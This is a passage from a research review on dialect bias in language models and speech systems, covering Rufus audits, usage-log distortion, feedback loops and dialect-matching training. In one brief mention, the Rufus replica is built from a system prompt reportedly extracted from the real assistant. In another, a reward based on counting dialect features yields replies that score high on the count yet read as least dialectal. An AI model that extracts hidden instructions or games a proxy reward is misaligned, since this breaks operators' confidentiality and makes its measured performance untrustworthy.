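People usually use a language model inside a product, where it can answer badly in ways that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for quality-of-service harms. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or that shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, and used Multi-VALUE to convert each one into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.

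They then made every version, including the standard one, less formal in three steps. They removed the capital letters, then removed the punctuation, then added typing errors. This gave 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of variety and style. Converting the prompts to Chicano English left many of them unchanged, while some of the Appalachian conversions changed the prompts so much that the researchers discarded them and tried again.

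The researchers entered all 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand, starting from a product's page if the question was about that product. They marked a reply as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it didn't have the information, and as incorrect if it was false or didn't point to the relevant details. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English, and significantly more unsure replies to those in Indian and Singaporean English.

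Typing errors made Rufus's replies worse, especially in the dialects. When "OLED TVs" was mistyped as "Olde TVs", for example, Rufus described their "vintage aesthetic". It recovered the intended meaning less often when the rest of the sentence was in a dialect. Among prompts with typing errors, Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies in Singaporean English than in standard English. With 30 prompts per combination, the audit could easily have missed smaller differences in the other dialects.

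Much of the problem came from questions that left out "is". Rufus got 6% (6 of 108) of questions wrong when they were worded as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", which a shopper might ask on a product's page. When the prompt left out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36), searching for other products instead of answering the question.

Rufus may have searched for more jackets because words without a verb look like a search on a shopping site. If so, it would probably respond the same way to a hurried speaker of standard English who typed "this jacket machine washable". That speaker could avoid the problem by writing a full sentence, but in AAE this already is a full sentence. The 36 prompts are probably about nine sentences in four styles, so the 69% is a rough figure, but the contrast with 6% is too large to put down to chance.

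Because typing prompts by hand is slow, Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from the real one. The copy also did worse with the dialects, and it agreed with Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to give an unsure answer. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two systems that each gave unsure answers to about 5% of prompts, independently of each other, would still agree on about 90% of them.

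The audit measures how Rufus handles text in these dialects, not how it treats the people who speak them. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge this and would have preferred prompts from real speakers, who might leave out "is" less often than Multi-VALUE does, or use slang that the tool doesn't produce.

### The tone of the replies

A reply can answer the question and still be insulting. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave text by native speakers of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. The varieties were standard American English, standard British English and eight others, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Scottish English. Native speakers of each variety then judged the replies.

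Replies to the eight other varieties were worse than replies to the two standard ones on every measure in the study's abstract: 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% for stereotyping, 15% for condescension and 9% for comprehension. Comprehension declined the least, so tests of accuracy alone would miss most of this harm. Asking the models to imitate the writer's style made comprehension worse and increased stereotyping.

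These percentages compare the varieties with each other and don't measure how often a user would receive a demeaning reply. The text for each variety came from existing sources, so the topics may have differed. But the judges spoke the varieties themselves and were better placed than outsiders to recognise condescension. Yang's tests of newer models didn't cover tone, so it's unclear whether tone has improved along with accuracy.

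### What models infer about the writer

Models can also judge the people who write to them. The best-known evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted an old method from linguistics, in which listeners hear one person speak in two dialects and describe each supposed speaker. They showed language models tweets in AAE and in standard English and asked about the author. According to Harvey and colleagues' summary, the models linked AAE with negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more criminality. The five models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and all are now old.

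Harvey and colleagues question whether those tweets differ only in dialect. The AAE tweets are real, but paid online workers wrote the standard versions, following instructions to fix the punctuation, remove emoticons and spell out abbreviations such as "lol". Many went further and wrote stiff, formal prose. One rewritten tweet includes the words "I would request you that you stop". The workers were supposed to keep most swear words, but in more than 10% of pairs the AAE tweet contains more swearing than its standard version. A model that rates the author of such an AAE tweet as more aggressive may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

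This weakens the evidence from the pairs, but Hofmann's study found the same kind of bias when it compared AAE and standard tweets that weren't versions of each other. Those comparisons don't depend on the workers' rewriting, though the tweets may differ in topic as well as dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 of the disputed pairs to ask whether comparing two people makes the bias worse. This matters because an employer might ask a model to rank applicants against each other. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, all superseded) rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated the two tweets in a pair first separately and then side by side. The researchers summarised the differences with an effect size:

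effect size = average difference in rating ÷ standard deviation of the differences

If standard tweets scored 0.4 points higher for intelligence on average, and the standard deviation was 0.8, the effect size would be 0.5, which researchers conventionally call medium.

Even when the models rated tweets separately, they gave those in standard English better scores on nearly every trait. The differences grew when the models rated tweets side by side, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama didn't show this increase consistently.

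The pattern across traits fits Harvey and colleagues' criticism. When the models rated tweets separately, the largest effects were for being articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated, and the smallest was for determination. A formal rewrite of a casual tweet is more polished, whatever the dialect, but it doesn't make the writer more determined. Prejudice could produce the same pattern, since people have long stereotyped AAE as inarticulate. As with ReDial, a casual version in standard English would help separate the two explanations.

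### Does it matter if the model is told the dialect?

Earlier research found that models show little bias when a prompt openly names someone's group, perhaps because post-training teaches them not to disparage people. Two newer studies found the opposite for dialect. In one of them, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) studied seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. All the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed this bias in their decisions too. Calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model a sentence in the dialect did.

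Kondapally and colleagues found that telling models which tweets were in AAE had mixed effects. The label widened the differences between ratings for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the models rated tweets side by side, but it reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets separately.

The conflict with earlier research may come from what was labeled. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting racial groups, but may have given much less thought to regional groups such as Bavarians. Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a tweet, not its author's race. To separate the effects of dialect and identity, researchers would need to vary both, presenting the same message in AAE and in standard English, with and without a statement that the writer is Black.

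### Would the same person get a better answer in standard English?

None of these studies had the same user ask a question in dialect, rewrite it in standard English and compare the answers. ReDial comes closest, since each problem exists in both dialects, but the AAE speakers rewrote standard English problems from seven existing tests of language models. A user who starts with her own question in AAE might write a less clear standard version than those in the tests, but she would know exactly what she meant to ask, which a hired rewriter has to work out.

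Lin and colleagues told models to restate each problem in standard English before answering it. This generally raised scores on the AAE problems, but not to the level that models reached on the standard problems without restating them. It also raised scores on the standard problems, so part of the benefit must come from restating a problem rather than from changing its dialect. Restating made the replies longer, which costs more if the user pays by the token.

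A model that misunderstands a question will carry the mistake into its standard English version. For example, it might take "you gon' write a python function" as a remark rather than a request. A user rewriting her own question wouldn't make this mistake, which is a reason to expect users to gain more from rewriting than the models did.

How much someone is likely to gain by writing in standard English instead of AAE depends heavily on the system. Judging by ReDial's results, a person who made that switch for 100 hard reasoning problems would get about three more right answers from GPT-5.5, which she might not think worth the effort. With Rufus, adding the word "is" could determine whether she gets an answer.

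## How does adaptation distort measurements of fairness?

Benchmarks and usage logs can lead to very different conclusions about whether an AI system serves dialect speakers as well as it serves everyone else. A benchmark such as ReDial puts the same questions to the system in African American English (AAE) and in standard English, which measures how well the system handles language that nobody has adjusted for it. A company can also use its logs to compare how often dialect speakers and other users get what they asked for. Those logs contain what people typed or said after adapting, and nothing from people who gave up.

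A system could therefore do badly on the benchmark but look almost fair in the logs, because its users have closed most of the gap themselves by changing how they speak or write.

### A worked example

Suppose a voice assistant succeeds on 90% of requests from speakers of the standard variety. Four numbers describe what happens to dialect speakers, and all the values here are invented:

- *a* is the share of their requests that they adjust for the machine (80%).
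- *A* is how often their adjusted requests succeed (88%).
- *N* is how often their unadjusted requests succeed (70%).
- *d* is the share of unadjusted requests that they never make, because they have stopped using the assistant.

The success rate in the log is the number of successful requests divided by the number of requests that people made:

logged success = [aA + (1 − a)(1 − d)N] ÷ [a + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

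A benchmark compares *N* with the standard speakers' rate, so it shows a gap of 20 points (90 − 70). If nobody has left, the log shows a much smaller one:

(0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.70) ÷ 1 = 84.4%, a gap of 5.6 points

If half of the unadjusted requests are missing, the gap shrinks again:

(0.8 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.70) ÷ 0.9 = 86.0%, a gap of 4.0 points

| Unadjusted requests never made (*d*) | Logged success | Gap in the log | Successes per 100 requests people wanted to make |
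|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 5.6 points | 84.4 |
| Half | 86.0% | 4.0 points | 77.4 |
| All | 88.0% | 2.0 points | 70.4 |

The log looks fairer as people leave, even though dialect speakers as a group are getting less and less from the assistant.

This assumes that only people who don't adapt leave. If those who adapt left at the same rate, the percentages in the log wouldn't change, but the log would still miss everyone who had gone. The people with the worst results are probably the first to leave, which makes the system look even better. Suppose half of the unadjusted requests would succeed 60% of the time and half 80%, so that the average is still 70%. If only the first half disappear, the gap in the log falls to 2.9 points.

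Adaptation hides a gap only if it improves the results. If nobody leaves, it hides *a* × (*A* − *N*), which is 14.4 of the 20 points here. The best language models have much smaller gaps, so adaptation can hide less. GPT-5.5's gap on the revised ReDial problems was only about 3 points, so the log would hide no more than that even if every AAE speaker switched to standard English. Adaptation could hide much more with speech recognisers, or with a product like Amazon's Rufus. Rufus usually failed when a question on a product's page left out "is", and a shopper who has learned to include it appears in Amazon's logs as a satisfied customer.

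### The effort that neither figure includes

In the example where nobody leaves, dialect speakers adjust 80 of every 100 requests. Of the other 20, 70% succeed, so only 14 requests in every 100 succeed without adjustment, compared with 90 for standard speakers if they never adjust. Neither the benchmark nor the log measures this effort, because the benchmark's questions come from test writers and the log records only the finished request.

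AAE speakers described this invisible labour to Cunningham and colleagues, who propose measuring it by counting how often users correct a system's output, type instead of speaking, or code-switch. Corrections are the easiest to count. Typing is harder, because someone who gives up on Siri may type the message in a different app. Code-switching is the hardest, because a recording of standard English doesn't show how the speaker talks at home. All three counts would miss the man who left his Google Home for his daughter to use, and his household's device would appear to work in Google's logs.

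The effort of adapting can also lead people to stop using a system. One of Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees said that anyone who has to change a sentence three or four times might as well do the job manually. A system that demands more effort may therefore lose more of the people who find adapting hard, and look fairer because they have left.

### Reading satisfaction from a log

The worked example assumes that a company knows which requests succeeded. Usually it has to guess from what users do next, and different groups may behave differently even when they are equally satisfied. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in two weeks of logs from 4 million American users of Bing. Older users looked more satisfied than younger ones on all four measures, but they also did more searches for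 a particular website, which are easy searches. One measure counted a click as successful if the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds, and slow readers would pass that test more easily.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers kept only searches where people of different ages had typed the same query, seen the same results and ended up on the same page. This cut the data from 32 million to 1.2 million results-page views, and much of the difference between age groups disappeared.

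The same method would fail with dialect. If an AAE speaker had rewritten her question in standard English, it would match other users' questions exactly, while a question in AAE would probably match none and drop out of the analysis. The audit would then be comparing only questions written in standard English.

Dialect speakers are also hard to identify. Mehrotra and colleagues knew the age and gender users gave at registration, but they also predicted both from each person's searches and discarded anyone whose prediction didn't match. An audit that identified AAE speakers from their messages would likewise exclude everyone who had adapted well enough to pass for a speaker of standard English.

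One of the four measures, the share of queries that users followed with a reworded version, comes closer to measuring effort. It would count someone who asked in AAE, got a useless answer and tried again in standard English. But it would miss the effort of people who adapted by using standard English from the start. They would rarely reword their queries, so they would look like the most satisfied users.

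### Do benchmarks exaggerate the harm, or do logs hide it?

Someone defending the logs could first point out that people rarely send chatbots anything like benchmark text. In Kou and colleagues' corrected count, only about 0.12% of opening messages to ChatGPT contained AAE features. Even if the true share were 1% and the system did 20 points worse on those messages, the average success rate across all messages would fall by only 0.2 points.

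Benchmark text may also differ from what dialect speakers write when they do use dialect. Kou and colleagues produced their test requests with rules, and they acknowledge that the requests don't match how often dialect features occur in real writing. Native speakers of six varieties compared dialogues from *DialectLLM* with ones from an earlier program, Trans-EnV, and chose the one that better represented how a user would write. They preferred *DialectLLM*'s in about 99% of cases, often because Trans-EnV's grammar was awkward or wrong. This suggests that some dialect tests use language nobody would send, though it doesn't prove that *DialectLLM*'s own text is realistic.

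There is also some reason to doubt that people adapt much to a fluent chatbot. Blevins found that people converge with ChatGPT about as much as with each other. A 2021 study by Bhatt and Rios found that people accommodated bots differently from humans, but they thought this was because their bots often replied incoherently. Blevins hypothesizes that people accommodate a coherent machine as they would anyone else, largely out of unconscious habit. If so, the language in recent logs may be close to what the same people would write to a stranger. The evidence is weak on this point, though, because Blevins's measure can't detect someone who avoids dialect from the first message to the last.

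A defender of dialect benchmarks would answer that it is circular to dismiss them because dialect is rare in usage logs. If people have learned that a system fails when they use their dialect, they will use it less, and it will be rarest in the logs where the system is worst. Counting African American English (AAE) in those logs therefore can't show whether AAE matters, because the system's failures may have lowered the count.

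Benchmarks also hold the question fixed, which logs can't do. Yang checked whether dialect versions keep their meaning by using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Sentences that Multi-VALUE had converted into five dialects scored above 0.98 against the originals, and tweets in AAE scored 0.92 against standard English versions written by people. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The check is coarse, since "she be working" and "she is working" would presumably score high too despite their different meanings, but it makes it less likely that dialect gaps come from differences in what the questions mean.

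Whether benchmarks or logs give the better measure of fairness depends on why people use standard English with machines, and the reason probably differs between speech and writing. For voice assistants, the case for benchmarks is stronger. Many AAE speakers report changing how they talk because the device gets their words wrong, and recognisers do make more errors on their unadjusted speech. The case for logs is stronger for typed messages than for speech. Many people also write standard English to their bank and their employer, and would probably use it with a chatbot that understood their dialect perfectly. These people rarely meet the problem that a poor score on dialect questions describes, but it still matters to anyone who would rather not switch and to people who can't.

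Researchers could come much closer to settling this by measuring *a*, *A*, *N* and *d* for the same people. They would have to recruit dialect speakers from the general population, since a list of current users leaves out those who have quit. For a few weeks, whenever participants wanted something from an assistant, they would record how they would ask a friend for it, then ask the assistant as they normally would. Researchers would then run both versions through the system to see how much participants had adjusted and what they gained by it. Participants would also note requests they decided not to make, and why.

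The researchers could then switch everyone to a system that handles the dialect well and tell half the participants that it does. If people had been adapting to avoid errors, those who were told should use more dialect and perhaps make more requests. If dialect stayed rare for months, habit or preference would be the better explanation, and the benchmark gap should be given less weight.

### What the theory of strategic classification adds

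Economists and computer scientists have a theory of how people adapt to machines, called strategic classification, although they developed it for a different situation. In this theory, an institution uses a program to make decisions about people, and people change the information the program uses. For example, someone applying for a loan might open extra lines of credit to raise her credit score. Researchers used to treat this mainly as a problem for the lender.

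Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what it costs the applicants:

burden = cost of the cheapest change that gets a person accepted

social burden = average burden among people who deserve to be accepted

social gap = one group's social burden − the other group's social burden

The burden of adapting counts even if a person decides not to adapt. It is a useful addition to measures of dialect gaps because it covers people who leave as well as those who adapt. Milli and colleagues point out that a high burden may stop a qualified person from taking part at all.

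A social gap can arise because one group starts further from what the program rewards. In one example, an employer treats grammatical errors in a job application as a sign of carelessness. But careful applicants who aren't native English speakers also make more errors than careful native speakers, so they have more to correct.

The gap can also arise because the same change costs one group more. If two groups start out alike but every change costs one of them κ times as much, then:

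social gap = (κ − 1) × the other group's social burden

Suppose standard speakers need an average of one extra second per request to make themselves understood, and dialect speakers need four. Dialect speakers then need three seconds more per request than standard speakers, even if both groups have the same success rate.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies an institution that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which can adapt more easily. This advantage may come from money, time, information or social connections. When the institution chooses a sensible rule, any mistakes it makes favour the group that can adapt more easily. It may accept unqualified people from that group and reject qualified people from the other.

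Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing adaptation for the disadvantaged group can backfire. In their example, people have a score from 0 to 1, and members of the disadvantaged group qualify if their true score is at least 0.3. At first, the institution accepts anyone who can raise their score to about 0.40, which every qualified member of this group can do. The institution then offers to pay about 44% of the group's costs. Because members can now afford larger changes, the institution raises the bar to about 0.55. Qualified members with true scores between 0.30 and 0.35 can no longer reach it, and those who still reach it pay more than before, even with the subsidy. The other group is also worse off, and only the institution gains.

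Teaching dialect speakers how to talk to Alexa would not make Alexa more demanding. Lenders raise their standards because applicants may be making themselves look better than they are, but a speech recogniser has no such standards to raise, and its makers gain nothing by misunderstanding anyone. A smaller risk remains, because Amazon might feel less pressure to improve Alexa if the lessons improved the figures in the logs.

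*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) fits adaptation to AI systems more closely. It distinguishes predictions about users, such as whether someone will repay a loan, from predictions made for users, such as search results and recommendations. In the second case, both sides want the predictions to be right, so users who change their input are cooperating with the system. The system should explain how it works so users can make the most useful changes. Voice assistants rarely do this, so their users have to guess, and they sometimes speak with exaggerated clarity, which may not help.

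However, their definition of aligned incentives compares only error rates. Incentives count as aligned if some system makes no more errors on what people send after adapting than the best possible system makes on what they would have sent without adapting. An AAE speaker who switches to standard English for Siri could easily meet this condition. Like a usage log, the definition omits the burden of switching.

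In the loan model, Milli and colleagues prove that once people adapt, a lender can improve on the rule it would have used if nobody adapted only by raising the social burden. A company that improves its speech recogniser's handling of AAE faces no such trade-off, because accuracy goes up and speakers have less need to adapt. The theory applies much better when a language model judges the writer, for example by ranking job applicants. A dialect speaker who rewrites her application for such a system is in the same position as the careful non-native speaker in Milli and colleagues' example.

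### Does adapted language become training data?

If developers train new systems on what people said to old ones, adaptation could preserve the accuracy gap between dialects. AAE speakers switch to standard English or stop using the system, so the recordings contain little AAE. The next version then learns little AAE, keeps making errors on it, and gives speakers the same reasons to adapt.

Google has described the first half of this loop in its own products. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, writes that Black users have learned to change their voices for speech recognition, so recordings from Google's products rarely contain natural AAE. Google used software that recognises dialect to look for the AAE it did have, but code-switching left too little, and privacy rules limited what it could use. Google therefore paid for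 a new collection, and Howard University reports that researchers gathered 600 hours of speech from AAE speakers in 32 states.

Google has access to the recordings, so it is a good source on what they contain, and its decision to pay for 600 hours of new speech suggests that it took the problem seriously. But Heldreth gives no figures for how much AAE the recordings contain or how much they would contain if nobody adapted. Without the second figure, it is hard to tell how much of the shortage comes from adaptation and how much from having too few AAE speakers among the users.

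Dialect is also rare in the data that developers use to train chatbots. Kou and colleagues' software flagged dialect in 0.81% of the prompts in one public collection used for post-training and 0.64% of those in another. Those figures are as rough as the software's count for ChatGPT messages, and they don't show why dialect is rare.

The second half of the loop, in which retraining makes things worse, rests mainly on theory and simulation. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a company that repeatedly retrains its system on data from whoever is still using it:

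next round's users = current users × share who stay + newcomers

The share of users who keep using a system depends on how well it works for them. In one simulation, two groups of equal size start with similar, high accuracy. By chance, the system does slightly worse for one group, so a few more of its members leave, and the next version fits the other group a little better. After 500 rounds, almost nobody is left from the group that the system served slightly worse at the start.

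Hashimoto and colleagues then tested an autocomplete program, which suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions on tweets, with AAE making up between 10% and 90% of the data. They had 1,000 online workers each retype ten tweets in either AAE or standard English with the program's help, then asked whether they would keep using it. From the answers, the researchers simulated what would happen over many rounds of retraining. With ordinary training, about 70% of the people typing AAE would stay each time. With a method that concentrates on the examples the program handles worst, about 85% would. The difference adds up. If 1,000 newcomers arrive each round and these rates hold, the number of users settles at:

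ordinary training: 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 3,300

alternative method: 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 6,700

Nobody in this experiment left or came back, and no program learned from what the workers typed. The workers who typed AAE may not have spoken it, and they couldn't adapt their language because they had to copy the tweets exactly. The experiment is therefore about losing users, not about users who stay and change their language.

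Unfairness could be harder to correct when users adapt to a system than when they leave it. A method that concentrates on the worst-handled examples needs those examples in its data. If an AAE speaker leaves after a few failures, her failed requests may still be in the log. But if she switches to standard English before her first request, the log contains only requests that the system handled well, so the method has no failures to concentrate on.

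So far, the loop hasn't stopped recognisers from improving for Black speakers. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, a 2026 recogniser made far fewer errors for them than one from 2020, but the error rate for white speakers fell by a larger proportion. A feedback loop might produce that gap, but differences in design or in other training data could explain it equally well. Developers also have sources of speech besides their own logs, and each one weakens the loop.

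A company could test whether the loop exists by training two copies of a recogniser, one on its ordinary logs and the other on the same logs plus natural speech that the same users recorded at home. It could then give each copy to a different group of African American English (AAE) speakers for several months. If the loop exists, people using the first copy should encounter more errors and adapt their speech more, and their recordings should contain less AAE for the next round of training.

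## Should the system adapt instead, and how?

A developer who wants to spare dialect speakers the work of adapting can make a system understand their dialect, reply in it, or both. Understanding and replying need different training and carry different risks. If the woman in Atlanta asks a chatbot, "Y'all think it's gonna rain on us Saturday?", she needs it to understand her, but she may not want the forecast in African American English (AAE).

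### Understanding more dialects

The obvious way to improve a speech recogniser trained on little AAE is to train it on more. The 600 hours of speech that Google paid for came from Project Elevate Black Voices, a partnership with Howard University in which more than 530 African Americans took part. Washingtonian reported in August 2025 that they earned up to $599 for three weeks of answering questions such as "What are your hobbies?" People may still speak more carefully for a research project than at home.

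A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. The choice of transcriber matters because someone who writes "he's a pastor" when the speaker said "he a pastor" trains the recogniser to replace the dialect with standard English.

Howard owns the recordings. At the time of the report, only Google and historically Black colleges and universities could use them, and the colleges had to apply with a specific project. These terms give a Black institution some control over how companies use the recordings, which it wouldn't have over a company's own logs. They also mean the recordings won't help AAE speakers who use Siri or Alexa unless Howard shares them more widely. Washingtonian gives no figures for how much Google's recognisers have improved, so it isn't yet clear what AAE speakers have gained.

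For text, rewriting users' messages in standard English before the model read them lowered accuracy on Zhang and Yu's customer messages, whereas training on a mixture of styles raised it. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens of real speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, including those of India, Nigeria, Jamaica and Hong Kong. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples of good answers. The table shows the models' scores before and after both stages of training, on a set of language-understanding tests and on a version of those tests in AAE.

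| Model | Standard English, before | AAE, before | Standard English, after | AAE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

The dialect gap shrank for all three models, but only Qwen3 became clearly better at AAE. Llama barely improved on AAE and got worse at standard English, and Gemma got worse at both. A company that reported only the gap could present all three as successes.

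Even Qwen3's improvement may not have come from the dialect text. Its AAE score fell to 50.3 after it trained on that text and rose only after the fine-tuning. No model in the comparison skipped the dialect text, so fine-tuning alone might have done as well. The researchers also weren't aiming at AAE, and in later stages they targeted Australian, Indian and Northern British English.

### Do chatbots already match their users?

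Language models readily imitate the style of a conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) had 16 models complete existing dialogues and compared their responses with what the human speakers had said. The models converged strongly on the style of the dialogue, often more than people did. Larger models converged less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions less than those without that training.

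This kind of convergence doesn't extend to dialect. A chatbot can copy how often someone uses pronouns and still reply in standard grammar. When Kou and colleagues applied the same measure to replies to requests in AAE, Singlish and standard English, the results hardly changed with the user's dialect.

Kou and colleagues therefore built a measure of dialect matching. They wrote 287 requests and put each one into standard American English and six other varieties. When scoring a reply, they ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request, so a chatbot earned nothing for repeating the user's own phrases. They then compared replies to each dialect request with replies to its standard version:

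convergence ratio = difference in dialect between the replies ÷ difference in dialect between the requests

Suppose AAE forms fill 60% of the possible places in the AAE requests and none in the standard ones. If they fill 15% of the places in replies to the AAE requests and 3% in replies to the standard ones, the ratio is:

(0.15 − 0.03) ÷ (0.60 − 0) = 0.2

A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differed as much as the requests did. For British spelling and Singlish, the replies had too few places to count, so the researchers used the number of dialect forms per 100 words.

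They applied the measure to 10 families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The models learn first from example answers, and then from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, a stage called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows the ratios for one model, OLMo-2-7B.

| User's language | Before post-training | After example answers | After DPO |
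|---|---|---|---|
| Informal standard English | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| British spelling | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Singlish | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| AAE | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Post-training made replies more standard for everyone, including British users. After DPO, replies matched informal English less in all 10 model families and British spelling less in nine. Formal requests were an exception, since OLMo-2-7B still matched them somewhat after DPO (0.141).

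The ratio for AAE seems to have had little room to fall, but that may be partly because the requests were artificial. With 225 real AAE tweets, it fell from 0.150 before post-training to 0.009 after DPO. The starting ratio depends heavily on how the researchers presented the tweets to the model, and with one format it was only 0.003.

Kou and colleagues also tested five commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The tested chatbots matched British spelling at 0.09 to 0.21 and AAE at no more than 0.01. They matched Nigerian Pidgin at 0.12 to 0.50, so a chatbot doesn't have to answer every stigmatised variety in standard English. They may treat Pidgin more like a separate language, and chatbots usually reply in the language the user writes in.

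Models can still write African American English (AAE) when asked for it by name. When asked this way, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of their rate in real AAE. But when it was told only to match the user's style and register, its convergence ratio rose from 0.001 to just 0.003.

### What the training favours

Two chatbots that answer everyone in standard English may have learned different preferences along the way. To find out, Kou and colleagues prepared pairs of replies that differed only in dialect, such as "your sister, who keep dragging you" and "your sister, who keeps dragging you". They measured how much a stage of training changed the model's probability of writing each version, and calculated a matching bonus:

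preference for matching = change for the matching reply − change for the standard reply

bonus = preference when the user writes in dialect − preference when the user writes in standard English

The changes are in log-probability per token. With invented numbers, suppose that for an AAE user, DPO raises the matching reply by 0.01 and the standard one by 0.05. For a standard English user, it raises the same two replies by 0.01 and 0.03:

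bonus = (0.01 − 0.05) − (0.01 − 0.03) = −0.02

In this example, training has pushed the model away from AAE for everybody, but furthest for the people who write in it.

The real bonus for AAE was −0.018 in OLMo-2-7B and negative in nine of the 10 families. After adjusting for each reply's length and how likely it already was, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all 10 families. The difference averaged 0.02, or about 2% per token, which is small for one word but adds up over a long reply.

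This looks like a preference for prestigious varieties, but the type of feature could also explain it. Writing "colour" for "color" is a different kind of change from using AAE grammar, and may be easier for a model to learn. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They devised this comparison after registering their predictions. The analysis they had registered gave results in the same direction in nine families, but the result was statistically clear in only two. Without the adjustment, one large model showed the opposite preference.

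For now, none of this changes what users see, because chatbots reply in standard English anyway. It could matter if developers tried to make chatbots match their users' dialects, since a model might learn to match British users sooner than speakers of African American English.

### Teaching a model to match

Kou and colleagues next tried to teach OLMo-2-1B, a very small model, to match the user's dialect. They repeated DPO with extra pairs that ranked an AAE or Singlish version of an answer above the standard version. Adding up to 20,000 of these pairs made no detectable difference. Adding 60,000, a third of the training data, raised the convergence ratio, but the model also began using dialect with people who wrote in standard English. In one run, its Singlish replies contained more than nine times as much Singlish as the user's message.

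To prevent this, the researchers designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs. For a dialect user, the preferred reply contains about as much dialect as the user's message. The rejected reply is in standard English in some pairs and has dialect in every sentence in others. For a standard English user, the standard reply is preferred to the one full of dialect. The control in the table had the same number of extra pairs, all in standard English.

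| OLMo-2-1B | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio for features left out of the training pairs | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| AAE in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singlish in replies, relative to the user's | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

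The calibrated pairs met two of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues set before seeing any results. The convergence ratio for features left out of training rose by much more than the required 0.02, and the model followed instructions as well as the control did.

The calibrated pairs failed the other three. They were supposed to bring the amount of dialect in replies closer to the user's than one-sided pairs did. They may have done so for Singlish, but the one-sided runs varied too much to be sure. For AAE, both methods produced replies with only about a sixth as much dialect as the user's messages.

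Replies were also supposed to use more dialect as the same request did, and to increase more steeply than with one-sided pairs, but they increased only weakly. With one-sided pairs, the amount of Singlish in replies rose 3.6 times as fast as in the requests, so a model could do well on this criterion by exaggerating the dialect.

The model's most serious failure was that it kept using dialect when asked for standard English. At 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, a 300-word cover letter would contain about two of them. Someone who chats in Singlish but needs a formal letter would have to find and remove them herself.

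Calibration mainly kept the model from overusing dialect. One-sided pairs rebuilt with the same software as the calibrated ones raised the convergence ratio slightly more (by 0.201 compared with 0.173), but Singlish replies then contained 10 times as much Singlish as the user's messages. Removing the pairs that penalise too much dialect increased the gain over the control from 0.173 to 0.583, but the model then used more than seven dialect features per 100 words even when asked for standard English.

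The method hardly worked on a second, larger model, Qwen3-8B. Calibrated pairs raised the ratio by 0.017, short of the required 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. Kou and colleagues had no outside participants, so they don't know whether AAE or Singlish speakers would like any of these replies.

Painter and colleagues found a further problem with counting dialect features. They trained models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English, in some cases by rewarding them automatically:

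reward = 0.8 × dialect features detected + 0.2 × closeness in meaning to a reference answer

They compared three training methods. The method that produced the most dialect features by this count also produced the replies that evaluators judged least dialectal. One reply mentioned decisions that "align with me core values", which combines a northern English pronoun with corporate language. Only two people judged each variety, but a separate analysis of the text also found few recognisable signs of dialect. Adding features is evidently not enough to make a reply sound like something a local person would say.

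### What speakers say they want

More speakers want systems to understand their dialect than to answer in it. The German survey *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* asked 327 dialect speakers which technologies they would find useful.

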